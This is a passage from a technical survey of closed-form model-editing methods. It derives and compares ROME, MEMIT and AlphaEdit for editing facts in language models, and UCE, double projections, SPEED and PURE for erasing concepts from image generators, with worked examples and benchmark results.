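A network that is still training can make an eraser ineffective in a similar way. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) trains an encoder that prepares data for transmission while hiding a private attribute. If the eraser stays fixed, the encoder can move the private information into directions that the eraser does not touch, so deleting the original directions exactly no longer protects the attribute. The paper therefore refits LEACE every five epochs (passes through the training data), with a separate projection for each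 value of the task label. Frequent refitting is practical because each fit requires only means and covariances.

Exact erasure can also remove more than the user wants. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) removes from a model's representation whatever it shares with the features that clinicians already use, in order to find medically useful signals that experts have overlooked. In the paper's toy case, the representation has four features, and the expert view contains a version of each, with correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. All four covariances are non-zero, so LEACE deletes everything, including the two features that are only weakly correlated with the expert view. The paper's alternative keeps the whitening step but deletes only directions whose correlation with the expert view exceeds a threshold. Any threshold between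 0.3 and 0.7 removes the first two features and keeps the others, but leaves some linear information about the expert view.

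## The case for formulas: writing facts into weights

Erasing a concept requires only the averages and covariances of the activations. Changing a fact also requires a new output, and no known formula supplies one. Researchers who edit facts in closed form therefore split the task, an approach called locate-then-edit. They find a layer where the model recalls the fact, compute the key for its subject, and use gradient descent to find a new value for that key. They then use linear algebra to solve for the weight change that makes the key return the new value.

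ROME, by Meng and colleagues, writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to thousands of facts with MEMIT. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) then confined the weight change to the null space of protected keys. All three methods edit W, the second matrix of a feed-forward block, and differ mainly in how they treat the keys already stored in W.

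### Finding the layer

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer by causal tracing, which measures how much a single activation contributes to a correct answer. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the normal run, they saved every activation. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the model fail to predict "Seattle". In the third run, they added the noise again but reset one activation, at one token and one layer, to its saved value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carries information needed for the answer.

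They averaged the results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, gets right. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. They then restored only the outputs of feed-forward blocks at that token, ten neighbouring layers at a time, and recovered up to 6.6 points. The same test on attention recovered 1.6 points. When they froze the feed-forward blocks at their noisy values, restoring an activation in the lowest layers no longer helped. This suggests that feed-forward blocks in the middle of the network turn the subject's name into information about the subject. The pattern is only an average, though, and for "Mitsubishi Electric" the decisive activations were at "Mitsubishi",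 not the last word.

ROME edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, the centre of the causal-tracing effect for feed-forward blocks. Trial edits across layers and tokens also worked best at the subject's last token, in the middle layers. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between what causal tracing finds and where edits succeed, and Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) caution in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* that the edited layer is not necessarily where the model stores the fact. The formulas do not depend on where the fact is stored, because an edit only has to change what later layers receive. A layer can therefore be a good place to write a fact even if the model originally stored it elsewhere.

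### The key and the value

The key is the vector that enters W at the last token of the subject. Earlier words affect it, so Meng and colleagues computed the key with each of 20 short random texts before the subject and averaged the results. Without these texts, ROME's overall score on CounterFact, the set of deliberately false facts, fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The value comes from gradient descent. With all weights held fixed, the search replaces the output of the feed-forward block at that token with a trial vector z, and adjusts z to lower this loss:

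L(z) = average of −log P(new answer | random text + prompt) + penalty.

The first term falls as the new answer becomes more probable. The penalty measures how much z changes the model's predictions after "[subject] is a", so that a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris still describes it as a tower. ROME searches for z in at most 20 steps, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit run similar searches of 20 to 25 steps.

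Only the second step of the edit, computing the weight changes, is therefore closed-form, and it can be the faster step. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, finding the target vectors took 6.54 hours and computing the weight changes took 0.90 hours.

Dividing the edit into a search and a weight change still has advantages over ordinary fine-tuning. In GPT-2 XL the search adjusts 1,600 numbers, while W contains about ten million. The search also does not change the weights, so it cannot by itself damage any other fact. Any damage comes from the weight change, which the editor can analyse with linear algebra.

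### ROME: one fact

ROME's formula assumes that W already stores the old keys K and values V as well as least squares allows. It looks for a new matrix Ŵ that keeps ‖ŴK − V‖² as small as possible and returns the new value v\* exactly for the new key k\*. The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), with C = KKᵀ.

Because W is a least-squares solution, WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint Ŵk\* = v\* with a Lagrange multiplier Λ changes this condition to ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and the constraint then determines Λ. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. The old values no longer appear in this equation, and the old keys appear only through C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 keys collected on Wikipedia text.

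C reduces the update's effect on common keys. In the earlier example, W = [1, 0], the new key is (1, 1) and the desired output is 3. If C is the identity matrix, ROME's update is (1, 1), the same as the pseudoinverse solution. But if the editor also wants to keep the output for the key (1, 0) at 1, this update is unsuitable because it would raise that output to 2.

Now suppose the old keys are nine copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. ROME's update becomes (0.2, 1.8). The new key still returns 3. The output for the common key (1, 0) rises only from 1 to 1.2, while the output for the rare key (0, 1) rises from 0 to 1.8.

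Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL. They compared it with fine-tuning one layer, both with and without a cap on how far each weight could move, and with MEND, which trains an auxiliary network to turn gradients into weight changes.

| GPT-2 XL on CounterFact (%) | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
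| Fine-tuning with a cap | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Each baseline failed on paraphrases, on neighbouring subjects or on both. The edited models' writing showed the same difference. One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After ROME, GPT-2 XL credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine and still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer. After MEND, it described Millikan as working in medicine too. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME and capped fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

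### MEMIT: thousands of facts

ROME did not scale to many edits. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, it performed well for up to ten facts but was already deteriorating at 32. MEMIT solves for all the new facts together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, both methods balance preserving old associations against memorising new ones, but ROME imposes the new fact as an exact constraint while MEMIT only minimises the squared error. With K₀ and V₀ for the old keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ for the new ones, MEMIT minimises

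‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖².

The update is

ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁ and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ.

The update follows from two least-squares conditions. The new matrix must satisfy (W + ΔW)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ, and the old one satisfies WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. Subtracting the second condition from the first gives an equation that can be solved for ΔW. Nobody has a list of everything a model learned in training, so MEMIT replaces K₀K₀ᵀ with λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary text. The weight λ, typically 15,000, sets how much old associations count relative to new ones. In tests on GPT-J, raising it improved specificity but lowered efficacy and generalisation.

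With the same ten old keys as before, MEMIT's update for the example is about (0.11, 0.95). The new key returns 2.05 instead of 3, and the output for (1, 0) rises to 1.11. This kind of compromise has a drawback for small batches of edits, where ROME did better than MEMIT on paraphrases but was slightly less specific. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute ROME's advantage on paraphrases to its exact constraint.

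MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, so that no single matrix has to change much. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing found the largest role for feed-forward blocks. Gradient descent first finds a target for the activation after layer 8. MEMIT then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the required change. It runs the model again, because this edit has altered the inputs to later layers, then edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Using more of these layers improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity, while editing late feed-forward blocks or attention gave considerably worse results.

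The main test wrote 10,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J.

| GPT-J after 10,000 edits (%) | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

CounterFact scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so ROME did no better than chance. MEND left the model almost unchanged. Fine-tuning made the new answers probable but badly degraded the model's writing. A measure of how varied its text is fell from 622 to 294 with fine-tuning, but only to 620 with MEMIT. On 10,000 true facts from zsRE, MEMIT reached 96.7 per cent efficacy and 89.7 per cent on paraphrases, while fine-tuning reached 69.6 and 64.8 per cent.

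MEMIT can also add specialised knowledge. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used it to add the constellations of 289 stars to GPT-J, which raised the model's accuracy from 53 to 86 per cent. Each edit works in only one direction. After an edit stating that Tim Cook is the chief executive of Apple, the model needs a separate edit to name Cook when asked who runs Apple.

### AlphaEdit: an update that avoids protected keys

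MEMIT allows some damage to old associations if this improves the new ones enough. Fang and colleagues argue that this trade-off causes models to break down gradually under repeated editing. AlphaEdit instead requires that the update not change the output for any protected key.

AlphaEdit starts with a matrix K₀ whose columns are 100,000 keys from Wikipedia. Because K₀ has so many columns, AlphaEdit works with the smaller square matrix K₀K₀ᵀ, which has the same left null space. If xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, multiplying by x on the right gives ‖xᵀK₀‖² = 0, so xᵀK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, keeps those with eigenvalue zero as the columns of a matrix U, and forms the orthogonal projection P = UUᵀ. Since PK₀ = 0, an update of the form ΔP leaves the output for every protected key unchanged.

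Old associations then need no term in the objective. AlphaEdit chooses Δ to minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + ‖ΔP‖²,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second discourages changes to facts that the editor has already written, and the third keeps the update small and guarantees that the equation has a solution. Setting the derivative to zero gives

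ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

In the notation of Fang and colleagues, MEMIT's update for a series of edits is RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹. AlphaEdit inserts the projection P and replaces K₀K₀ᵀ, the term for the protected keys, with the identity matrix. P depends only on the protected keys, so the editor computes it once and reuses it for every edit.

In the example, protecting (1, 0) means that P sets the first coordinate to zero, which turns the new key (1, 1) into (0, 1). Only the second weight can now change, so it must add the missing 2, and the projected update is (0, 2). The new matrix [1, 2] returns 3 for the new key and still returns 1 for the protected one. The projected update has length 2, compared with about 1.41 for the unconstrained update (1, 1), which changes both weights.

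The projected update must be larger when the new key is closer to the protected ones. For the key (1, 0.1), it would be (0, 20). For (2, 0), a multiple of the protected key, no permitted update could change the output.

The update (0, 2) omits AlphaEdit's size penalty. With the penalty at its published weight of one, the formula gives (0, 1), and the output for the new key reaches only 2. For a single new key k with no earlier edits, the formula closes a fraction ‖Pk‖²/(‖Pk‖² + 1) of the gap between the old output and the desired one. This fraction is one half in the example but would be 99 per cent if the projected key had length ten.

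| Update in the example | ΔW | Output for new key (1, 1) | Output for protected key (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| ROME, C = I | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| ROME, ten old keys | (0.2, 1.8) | 3 | 1.2 |
| MEMIT, ten old keys | (0.11, 0.95) | 2.05 | 1.11 |
| AlphaEdit, penalty of one | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| AlphaEdit, no penalty | (0, 2) | 3 | 1 |

### Preservation by construction

Fang and colleagues present their result as a proof that "the output of post-edited LLMs remains unchanged when queried about the preserved knowledge". The argument for one matrix extends to the whole network. If every key that a prompt produces at the first edited layer lies in the protected span, that layer's output does not change, so the next edited layer receives the same input as before. If that layer's keys are also protected, its output does not change either. The same reasoning applies at each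 later edited layer, so the model's answer cannot change, however many edits are made.

Advocates of formulas consider this the decisive difference from fine-tuning, which doesn't guarantee that other facts stay the same because its usual loss measures only the new fact. In the example, gradient descent from zero ends at (1, 1) and doubles the output for (1, 0), even though the loss falls to zero. A cap on the weight changes limits their size but not their direction, which may explain why capped fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL protected most neighbouring facts but failed on half the paraphrases.

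The proof requires an exact null space, but with real keys the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ are seldom exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats those below 0.01 as zero. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the same ideal of zero change "by construction" but stresses that the null space is only approximate in practice. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and credits AlphaEdit's preservation mainly to its size penalty. The guarantee also covers only what the sampled keys represent. When Fang and colleagues cut the sample for LLaMA3 to a tenth of its size, specificity on CounterFact fell from 67.9 to 56.1 per cent, while efficacy fell only from 98.9 to 95.2 per cent.

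Gradient descent can also provide the guarantee if its steps are projected. Fang and colleagues took their projection from Adam-NSCL, a method for training networks on one task after another. In the example, gradient descent that starts from zero and projects every step with P also ends at (0, 2). The argument from construction is therefore strongest against unconstrained fine-tuning.

### AlphaEdit's original experiments

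Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA3. They made 2,000 edits to each model in 20 successive batches of 100. The seven baselines were fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT, MEND, InstructEdit (an extension of MEND), PRUNE and RECT. PRUNE limits how sensitive the edited matrix becomes to small changes in its input, and RECT regularises the update to avoid excessive changes. The table gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity, in that order, for AlphaEdit and three of the baselines.

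| Model and method | CounterFact (%) | ZsRE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, unedited | 7.9 / 10.6 / 89.5 | 37.0 / 36.3 / 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3 / 67.8 / 46.6 | 30.5 / 30.2 / 15.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 34.6 / 31.3 / 18.5 |
| RECT | 66.1 / 63.6 / 61.4 | 86.1 / 80.5 / 31.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 94.5 / 91.1 / 32.6 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 / 18.6 / 83.1 | 26.3 / 25.8 / 27.4 |
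| Fine-tuning | 92.2 / 72.4 / 43.4 | 72.4 / 68.9 / 19.7 |
| MEMIT | 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 | 94.9 / 90.2 / 30.4 |
| RECT | 98.8 / 86.6 / 72.2 | 96.4 / 91.2 / 27.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 | 99.8 / 96.0 / 28.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 / 24.3 / 78.5 | 22.2 / 31.3 / 24.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.6 / 42.2 / 57.1 | 37.1 / 33.3 / 10.4 |
| MEMIT | 94.7 / 85.8 / 60.5 | 79.2 / 71.4 / 26.4 |
| RECT | 92.2 / 81.2 / 65.1 | 81.0 / 73.1 / 24.9 |
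| AlphaEdit | 99.5 / 94.0 / 66.4 | 94.8 / 86.1 / 25.9 |

AlphaEdit had the best result in every column except specificity on ZsRE, where MEMIT was slightly ahead in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained closely matching scores at the same number of edits. AlphaEdit's advantage was largest in LLaMA3, where MEMIT broke down. In GPT-J, MEMIT wrote new facts almost as reliably, and AlphaEdit's main gain was in specificity. The comparison with fine-tuning is less informative because the baseline was simple and stronger versions such as LocFT-BF now exist.

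Even AlphaEdit lowered LLaMA3's specificity on CounterFact from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent. One CounterFact edit changes the model's location for Acolman, a Mexican municipality, to Poland, and the benchmark then tests whether the model still places Guadalajara and Cancún in Mexico. These places probably have keys similar to Acolman's, and the projection protects them only as far as the sampled keys cover the same directions.

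AlphaEdit's advantage was clearer on tests of general ability. On six language tasks, including MMLU, LLaMA3 kept its original performance after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while the baseline methods reduced its scores to nearly zero after 2,000. Adding the projection to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT improved their editing scores by 28 per cent on average and their general-ability scores by 43 per cent.

Fang and colleagues also compared AlphaEdit with GRACE, which stores edits in a separate codebook and leaves the original weights unchanged. In LLaMA3, GRACE had higher specificity on CounterFact, at 72.2 per cent, but scored only 50.1 per cent on paraphrases, compared with AlphaEdit's 94.2. Models edited with AlphaEdit were poor at reasoning from the new facts. On MQuAKE, whose questions combine an edited fact with others, AlphaEdit scored 5.0 in GPT-J and MEMIT scored 3.4. Step-by-step reasoning raised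 these scores only to 9.1 and 6.1.

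## The case for formulas: removing concepts from image generators

An editor removing a concept from an image generator can usually skip the gradient search that ROME and its successors need to find a target value. To stop a model from imitating Van Gogh, an editor can make the name "Van Gogh" produce the same internal signal as the word "art", which the model can already compute. The weights that produce this signal are linear maps, so a least-squares formula can find the whole edit.

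### How a prompt reaches the image

Most tests of these edits use Stable Diffusion, a family of diffusion models. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image over many steps. At each step, a network called a U-Net estimates the remaining noise, and the model removes some of it. A separate text encoder, CLIP, turns each token of the prompt into an embedding vector c.

The prompt influences the image through the U-Net's cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies each token's embedding c by two matrices to get an attention key Wₖc and an attention value Wᵥc. It also computes a query vector for each region of the image. The layer scores each query against every token's attention key, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the attention values. Roughly, Wₖ affects where in the image a word acts, and Wᵥ affects what the word contributes there.

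An editor can treat each matrix as a separate memory, like the one ROME edits, that takes the embedding c as input and outputs the concept's content, Wc. As in a language model, the rest of the network is nonlinear, so even an exact change to Wc does not guarantee a particular change in the image.

### UCE: giving one concept the output of another

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced the standard closed-form method, UCE. The editor lists the concepts to erase, a substitute for each, and the concepts to preserve. Let C₁, C\* and C₀ hold their embeddings as columns, and let W₀ be the original matrix. UCE chooses the new matrix W that minimises

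‖WC₁ − W₀C\*‖² + ‖WC₀ − W₀C₀‖².

The first term gives each target the output of its substitute, and the second keeps the preserved concepts where they were. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update

ΔW = W₀(C\* − C₁)C₁ᵀ(C₁C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)⁻¹.

This is MEMIT's formula with a list of named concepts in place of a sample of ordinary text. If the lists are short, the matrix in the last bracket has no inverse, so editors add a ridge penalty. *Empty SPACE* (2026) points out that this penalty also helps preserve other concepts. An earlier method, TIME, relied on the penalty alone. The penalty protects every direction equally, so an edit that makes the generator show doctors as women might do the same to teachers.

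The substitute for an artist's style can be "art", and the substitute for nudity is the empty prompt. UCE can also reduce bias, for instance by adding multiples of the "male" and "female" embeddings to "doctor" before computing the desired output. The right multiples are not known beforehand, so UCE generates images, measures the gender proportions, adjusts the multiples and solves again. Across 35 professions, the average deviation from an equal gender ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.22 with this loop, compared with 0.44 for TIME.

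UCE can erase many concepts at once, but erasing too many makes the model's images match their captions less well. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased between 1 and 1,000 artists while listing the rest of the 1,000 for preservation. They generated images from ordinary captions and scored how well each image matched its caption. The score was 31.3 for the original model, 30.1 after 100 erasures and 21.1 after 500.

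### Fine-tuning with ESD

ESD, the usual fine-tuned baseline, comes from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues, 2023). Like UCE, it needs only the concept's name and no images. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the model and uses it to teach a second copy to steer away from the concept. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives its loss as the average of

‖ε(x, c) − (ε₀(x) − η[ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x)])‖²,

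where x is a noisy image, ε is the edited model's estimate of the noise and ε₀ is the frozen model's, with or without the prompt c. The difference in square brackets is what the prompt adds to the estimate. ESD subtracts η times this difference from the estimate made without a prompt, and trains the second copy to give the result whenever it receives c. The variant ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u trains the other layers.

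ESD's loss is closer to the editor's real aim than UCE's, because it measures the output of the whole U-Net. But it has no term for other concepts, which *CRCE* (2025) names as a key limitation. Each ESD edit also takes 200 gradient steps in the experiments of *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), compared with one least-squares update for each UCE edit.

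Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues compared UCE with ESD-u on ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, erasing one at a time from Stable Diffusion. An image classifier recognised the erased object in 78.2 per cent of images before editing, 12.6 per cent after ESD-u and 2.6 per cent after UCE. For the other nine objects, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent with ESD-u but rose slightly, to 79.8, with UCE, even without a list of concepts to preserve. ESD-u, which uses fine-tuning, was better at removing nudity, reducing the number of images that a detector flagged by 64 per cent, against 49 per cent for UCE, but it changed unrelated images more.

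### Two projections

UCE's second term penalizes changes to preserved concepts but does not prevent them. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the change to a preserved concept relative to the change to the target. For a single target c with substitute c\*, let r = W₀(c\* − c) be the desired change and N the matrix that UCE inverts. The update is then rcᵀN⁻¹. It changes the target's output by r(cᵀN⁻¹c) and a preserved concept p's output by r(cᵀN⁻¹p), so both changes are multiples of r. If cᵀN⁻¹p is at least λ times cᵀN⁻¹c, UCE changes the preserved concept's output at least λ times as much as the target's.

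The overlap in this theorem, cᵀN⁻¹p, can be zero even when the target c and the preserved concept p point in similar directions. Let c = (1, 0) and p = (0.8, 0.6). Without a size penalty, the overlap is zero, and UCE makes the full change to the target without changing p's output. With a penalty of 0.5, the target's output makes 53 per cent of the desired change, and p's output moves by 25 per cent of the desired change. The theorem therefore applies when the editor adds a penalty, as is usual, or when the target is a linear combination of the preserved concepts.

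The double-projection method works in two steps:

1. It chooses a substitute. The editor lists harmless concepts, whose embeddings span a "safe subspace", and the method projects the target orthogonally onto it. The result is the safe vector nearest to the target, which generally keeps the weight change small. If the list has only one concept, that concept serves as the substitute, as in UCE.
2. It computes an update that must satisfy ΔWC₀ = 0. With P for the projection onto the null space of the preserved concepts, as in AlphaEdit, the update is ΔW = r(Pc)ᵀ/‖Pc‖².

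In the example, the second step makes the full change to the target and leaves p unchanged, but its update is 2.7 times as large as the penalised one. If the target lies in the span of the preserved concepts, no edit can change it and leave all of them unchanged. The editor can then protect only the strongest directions in C₀, which limits how much the preserved concepts change but does not keep them exactly fixed.

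Zhang and colleagues repeated the ten-object test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and added five artists. Besides ESD, they included ConceptPrune, which deletes neurons, and AGE, an adversarial training method. The table gives average percentages. "Target" is how often a classifier still recognised the erased concept, and "loss" is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on the other concepts.

| Method | Objects: target | Objects: loss | Artists: target | Artists: loss |
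|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.9 | – | 79.5 | – |
| ESD | 7.2 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| ConceptPrune | 5.7 | 32.5 | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| AGE | 9.6 | 5.6 | 17.2 | 6.7 |
| UCE | 7.8 | 6.7 | 14.5 | 1.1 |
| Double projection | 0.8 | 2.4 | 11.7 | 0.5 |

UCE no longer erased objects better than ESD, but it still did far less damage. AGE preserved objects slightly better than UCE, so not every trained method is destructive. The double projection had the best averages throughout. Its advantage over UCE in erasing objects came almost entirely from the cassette player and the golf ball. UCE edits only the last token of a name, so it replaced "ball" with "sphere" and left "golf" intact. Without those two objects, the target averages would be 1.3 per cent for UCE and 0.8 for the double projection. Each object had a single substitute in this test, such as "temple" for "church", so the results mainly support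 the second projection.

Preservation was still imperfect because the text encoder adds information about a word's position and neighbours, so the embedding of "church" in a real prompt is not exactly the vector the editor protected. On FLUX, a newer model that generates images by flow matching, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by editing the embedding layer, before the encoder adds position information. The double projection left 1.0 per cent of targets recognisable and lowered the score for other objects by 0.6 points, compared with 23.9 per cent and 2.2 points for UCE. Zhang and colleagues left ESD out of the comparison because its loss needs a noise estimate, which flow-matching models do not make. Formulas can often be moved between model designs more easily. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as applicable to any architecture with linear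 cross-attention maps.

### SPEED: choosing what to protect

*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also confines the update to the null space of preserved concepts, starting from AlphaEdit's objective. It shows that a longer list of preserved concepts can make preservation worse, because each new concept usually removes another direction from the null space. When too few directions remain for the edit, an editing method has to treat some protected directions as free, which makes the protection approximate.

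SPEED therefore refines the list in three ways. It first computes an edit without any protection, measures how far this edit would move each concept on the list, and keeps only the concepts that would move more than average. It then adds variations of these concepts, made by shifting their embeddings in the directions that change W's output least. Finally, it requires the edit to leave W's output unchanged for two inputs that are the same for every prompt, the start token and the empty prompt.

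These refinements account for most of the benefit. In one test, Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how much images in the styles of Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio changed, using the Fréchet inception distance, a statistical comparison of two sets of images that is lower when they are more alike. AlphaEdit's objective alone gave an average of 50.4, worse than UCE's 44.5. Adding the exact constraints lowered the average to 48.2, filtering the list lowered it to 38.0, and adding the variations lowered it to 29.4. Two trained baselines did worse than any of these. ConAbl, which fine-tunes the cross-attention weights, averaged 70.8, and MACE, which trains a small adapter for each concept and merges the adapters with a formula, averaged 64.0.

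The largest comparison erased up to 100 celebrities at once. The table shows how often a celebrity detector recognised the erased people and 100 others whom the model should still be able to depict.

| Method | 10 erased: targets / others (%) | 100 erased: targets / others (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.0 / 89.7 | 90.2 / 89.7 |
| ConAbl | 60.8 / 77.9 | 42.9 / 58.8 |
| MACE | 1.6 / 87.7 | 4.8 / 80.2 |
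| UCE | 0.2 / 71.2 | 0.0 / 20.9 |
| SPEED | 1.8 / 89.1 | 5.9 / 85.5 |

With 100 celebrities, UCE removed every target but ruined the model, whose images no longer matched ordinary captions. This is much worse than the result for 100 artists, so the number of concepts UCE can erase probably depends on what they are and which other concepts the editor lists. SPEED erased almost as many targets as MACE, the strongest trained method, but preserved more of the other people and took seconds rather than about half an hour.

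Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, object to all edits that add a matrix to W. In a small experiment with the concept "cat", halving the weights had a negligible effect, while rotating the layer's outputs together changed what the model drew. They conclude that meaning depends more on direction than on length, and replace W with QW, where Q is a rotation or reflection computed by formula. Q preserves the outputs' lengths and the angles between them, but it acts on every output of the layer. The method therefore again uses least squares to keep other concepts approximately in place, without SPEED's exact constraint.

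### Prompts that describe the concept in other words

All these edits represent a concept by the text encoder's response to its name or to a few short prompts containing it. But a user may describe a character or style without naming it, and *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* reports that such paraphrases consistently bypass existing closed-form edits. It proposes PURE, which keeps the formula but takes its directions from activations recorded while the model generates images. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) extend this method as CASE in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*.

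The first experiment tested whether activations generalise better than text embeddings. It used the same six short prompts per concept to build one set of directions from embeddings and another from activations, then trained a linear probe on each set. On new, varied prompts, the text-based probe detected the concept 12 per cent of the time. The activation-based probe detected it 64 per cent of the time, even when both sets of directions came from only six vectors.

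To make an edit, PURE generates images from the prompts for the target, using ten random starting points and ten denoising steps for each. At every cross-attention layer, it records the output, averages it over the image and finds the main directions in the results. It does the same for concepts to preserve. If P_F and P_R are the orthogonal projections onto the target's directions and the preserved ones, the edit multiplies both Wₖ and Wᵥ by

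E = I − P_F(I − P_R).

E leaves any vector within the preserved directions unchanged, because I − P_R sends it to zero. For other vectors, E sets aside the preserved part and removes the target directions from the rest. If the two sets of directions overlap, some of the target remains. For example, if the target direction is (1, 0) and the preserved direction is (0.8, 0.6), E turns (1, 0) into (0.64, 0).

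Multiplying Wᵥ by E has the same effect as filtering the layer's output, because that output is an average of attention values. This argument does not apply to Wₖ, because the layer compares Wₖ's outputs with queries rather than averaging them.

Moon and colleagues tested nine named concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 10,000 varied prompts each. The table shows how often a detector found the erased concept, and then how often it found related concepts that should have remained. Receler is another trained method, and CURE is a closed-form method that deletes directions found in text embeddings.

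| Method | Styles (%) | Characters (%) | Celebrities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.5 / 63.6 | 85.5 / 66.3 | 68.5 / 62.1 |
| ESD | 10.3 / 40.8 | 1.4 / 31.0 | 7.8 / 46.7 |
| Receler | 3.3 / 28.7 | 0.6 / 15.2 | 2.0 / 39.9 |
| MACE | 18.9 / 45.4 | 2.9 / 33.7 | 0.1 / 34.1 |
| UCE | 37.2 / 14.0 | 1.1 / 48.2 | 0.2 / 47.4 |
| CURE | 42.7 / 58.7 | 46.3 / 58.3 | 48.2 / 58.9 |
| PURE (CASE) | 20.7 / 60.1 | 7.7 / 59.8 | 10.2 / 60.7 |

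The objection clearly holds for CURE, and for UCE on artistic styles. UCE almost eliminated characters and celebrities even with varied prompts, but it also damaged related concepts. PURE preserved those concepts almost completely and erased far more than CURE. The trained methods usually erased more than PURE but damaged related concepts much more, so the choice between them depends on whether thorough erasure or preserving related concepts matters more.

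The choice of prompts also explains part of the weakness. When Moon and colleagues replaced the short prompts for the character Pikachu with more natural descriptions, both the text-based and the activation-based edits erased more. Adding further descriptions to the text-based edit strengthened erasure but harmed related characters, while adding them to the activation-based edit improved preservation. PURE still needs a list of concepts to preserve. Without one, it removed Pikachu almost completely but also removed much of the model's ability to draw other characters.

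## The case for gradient-based editing

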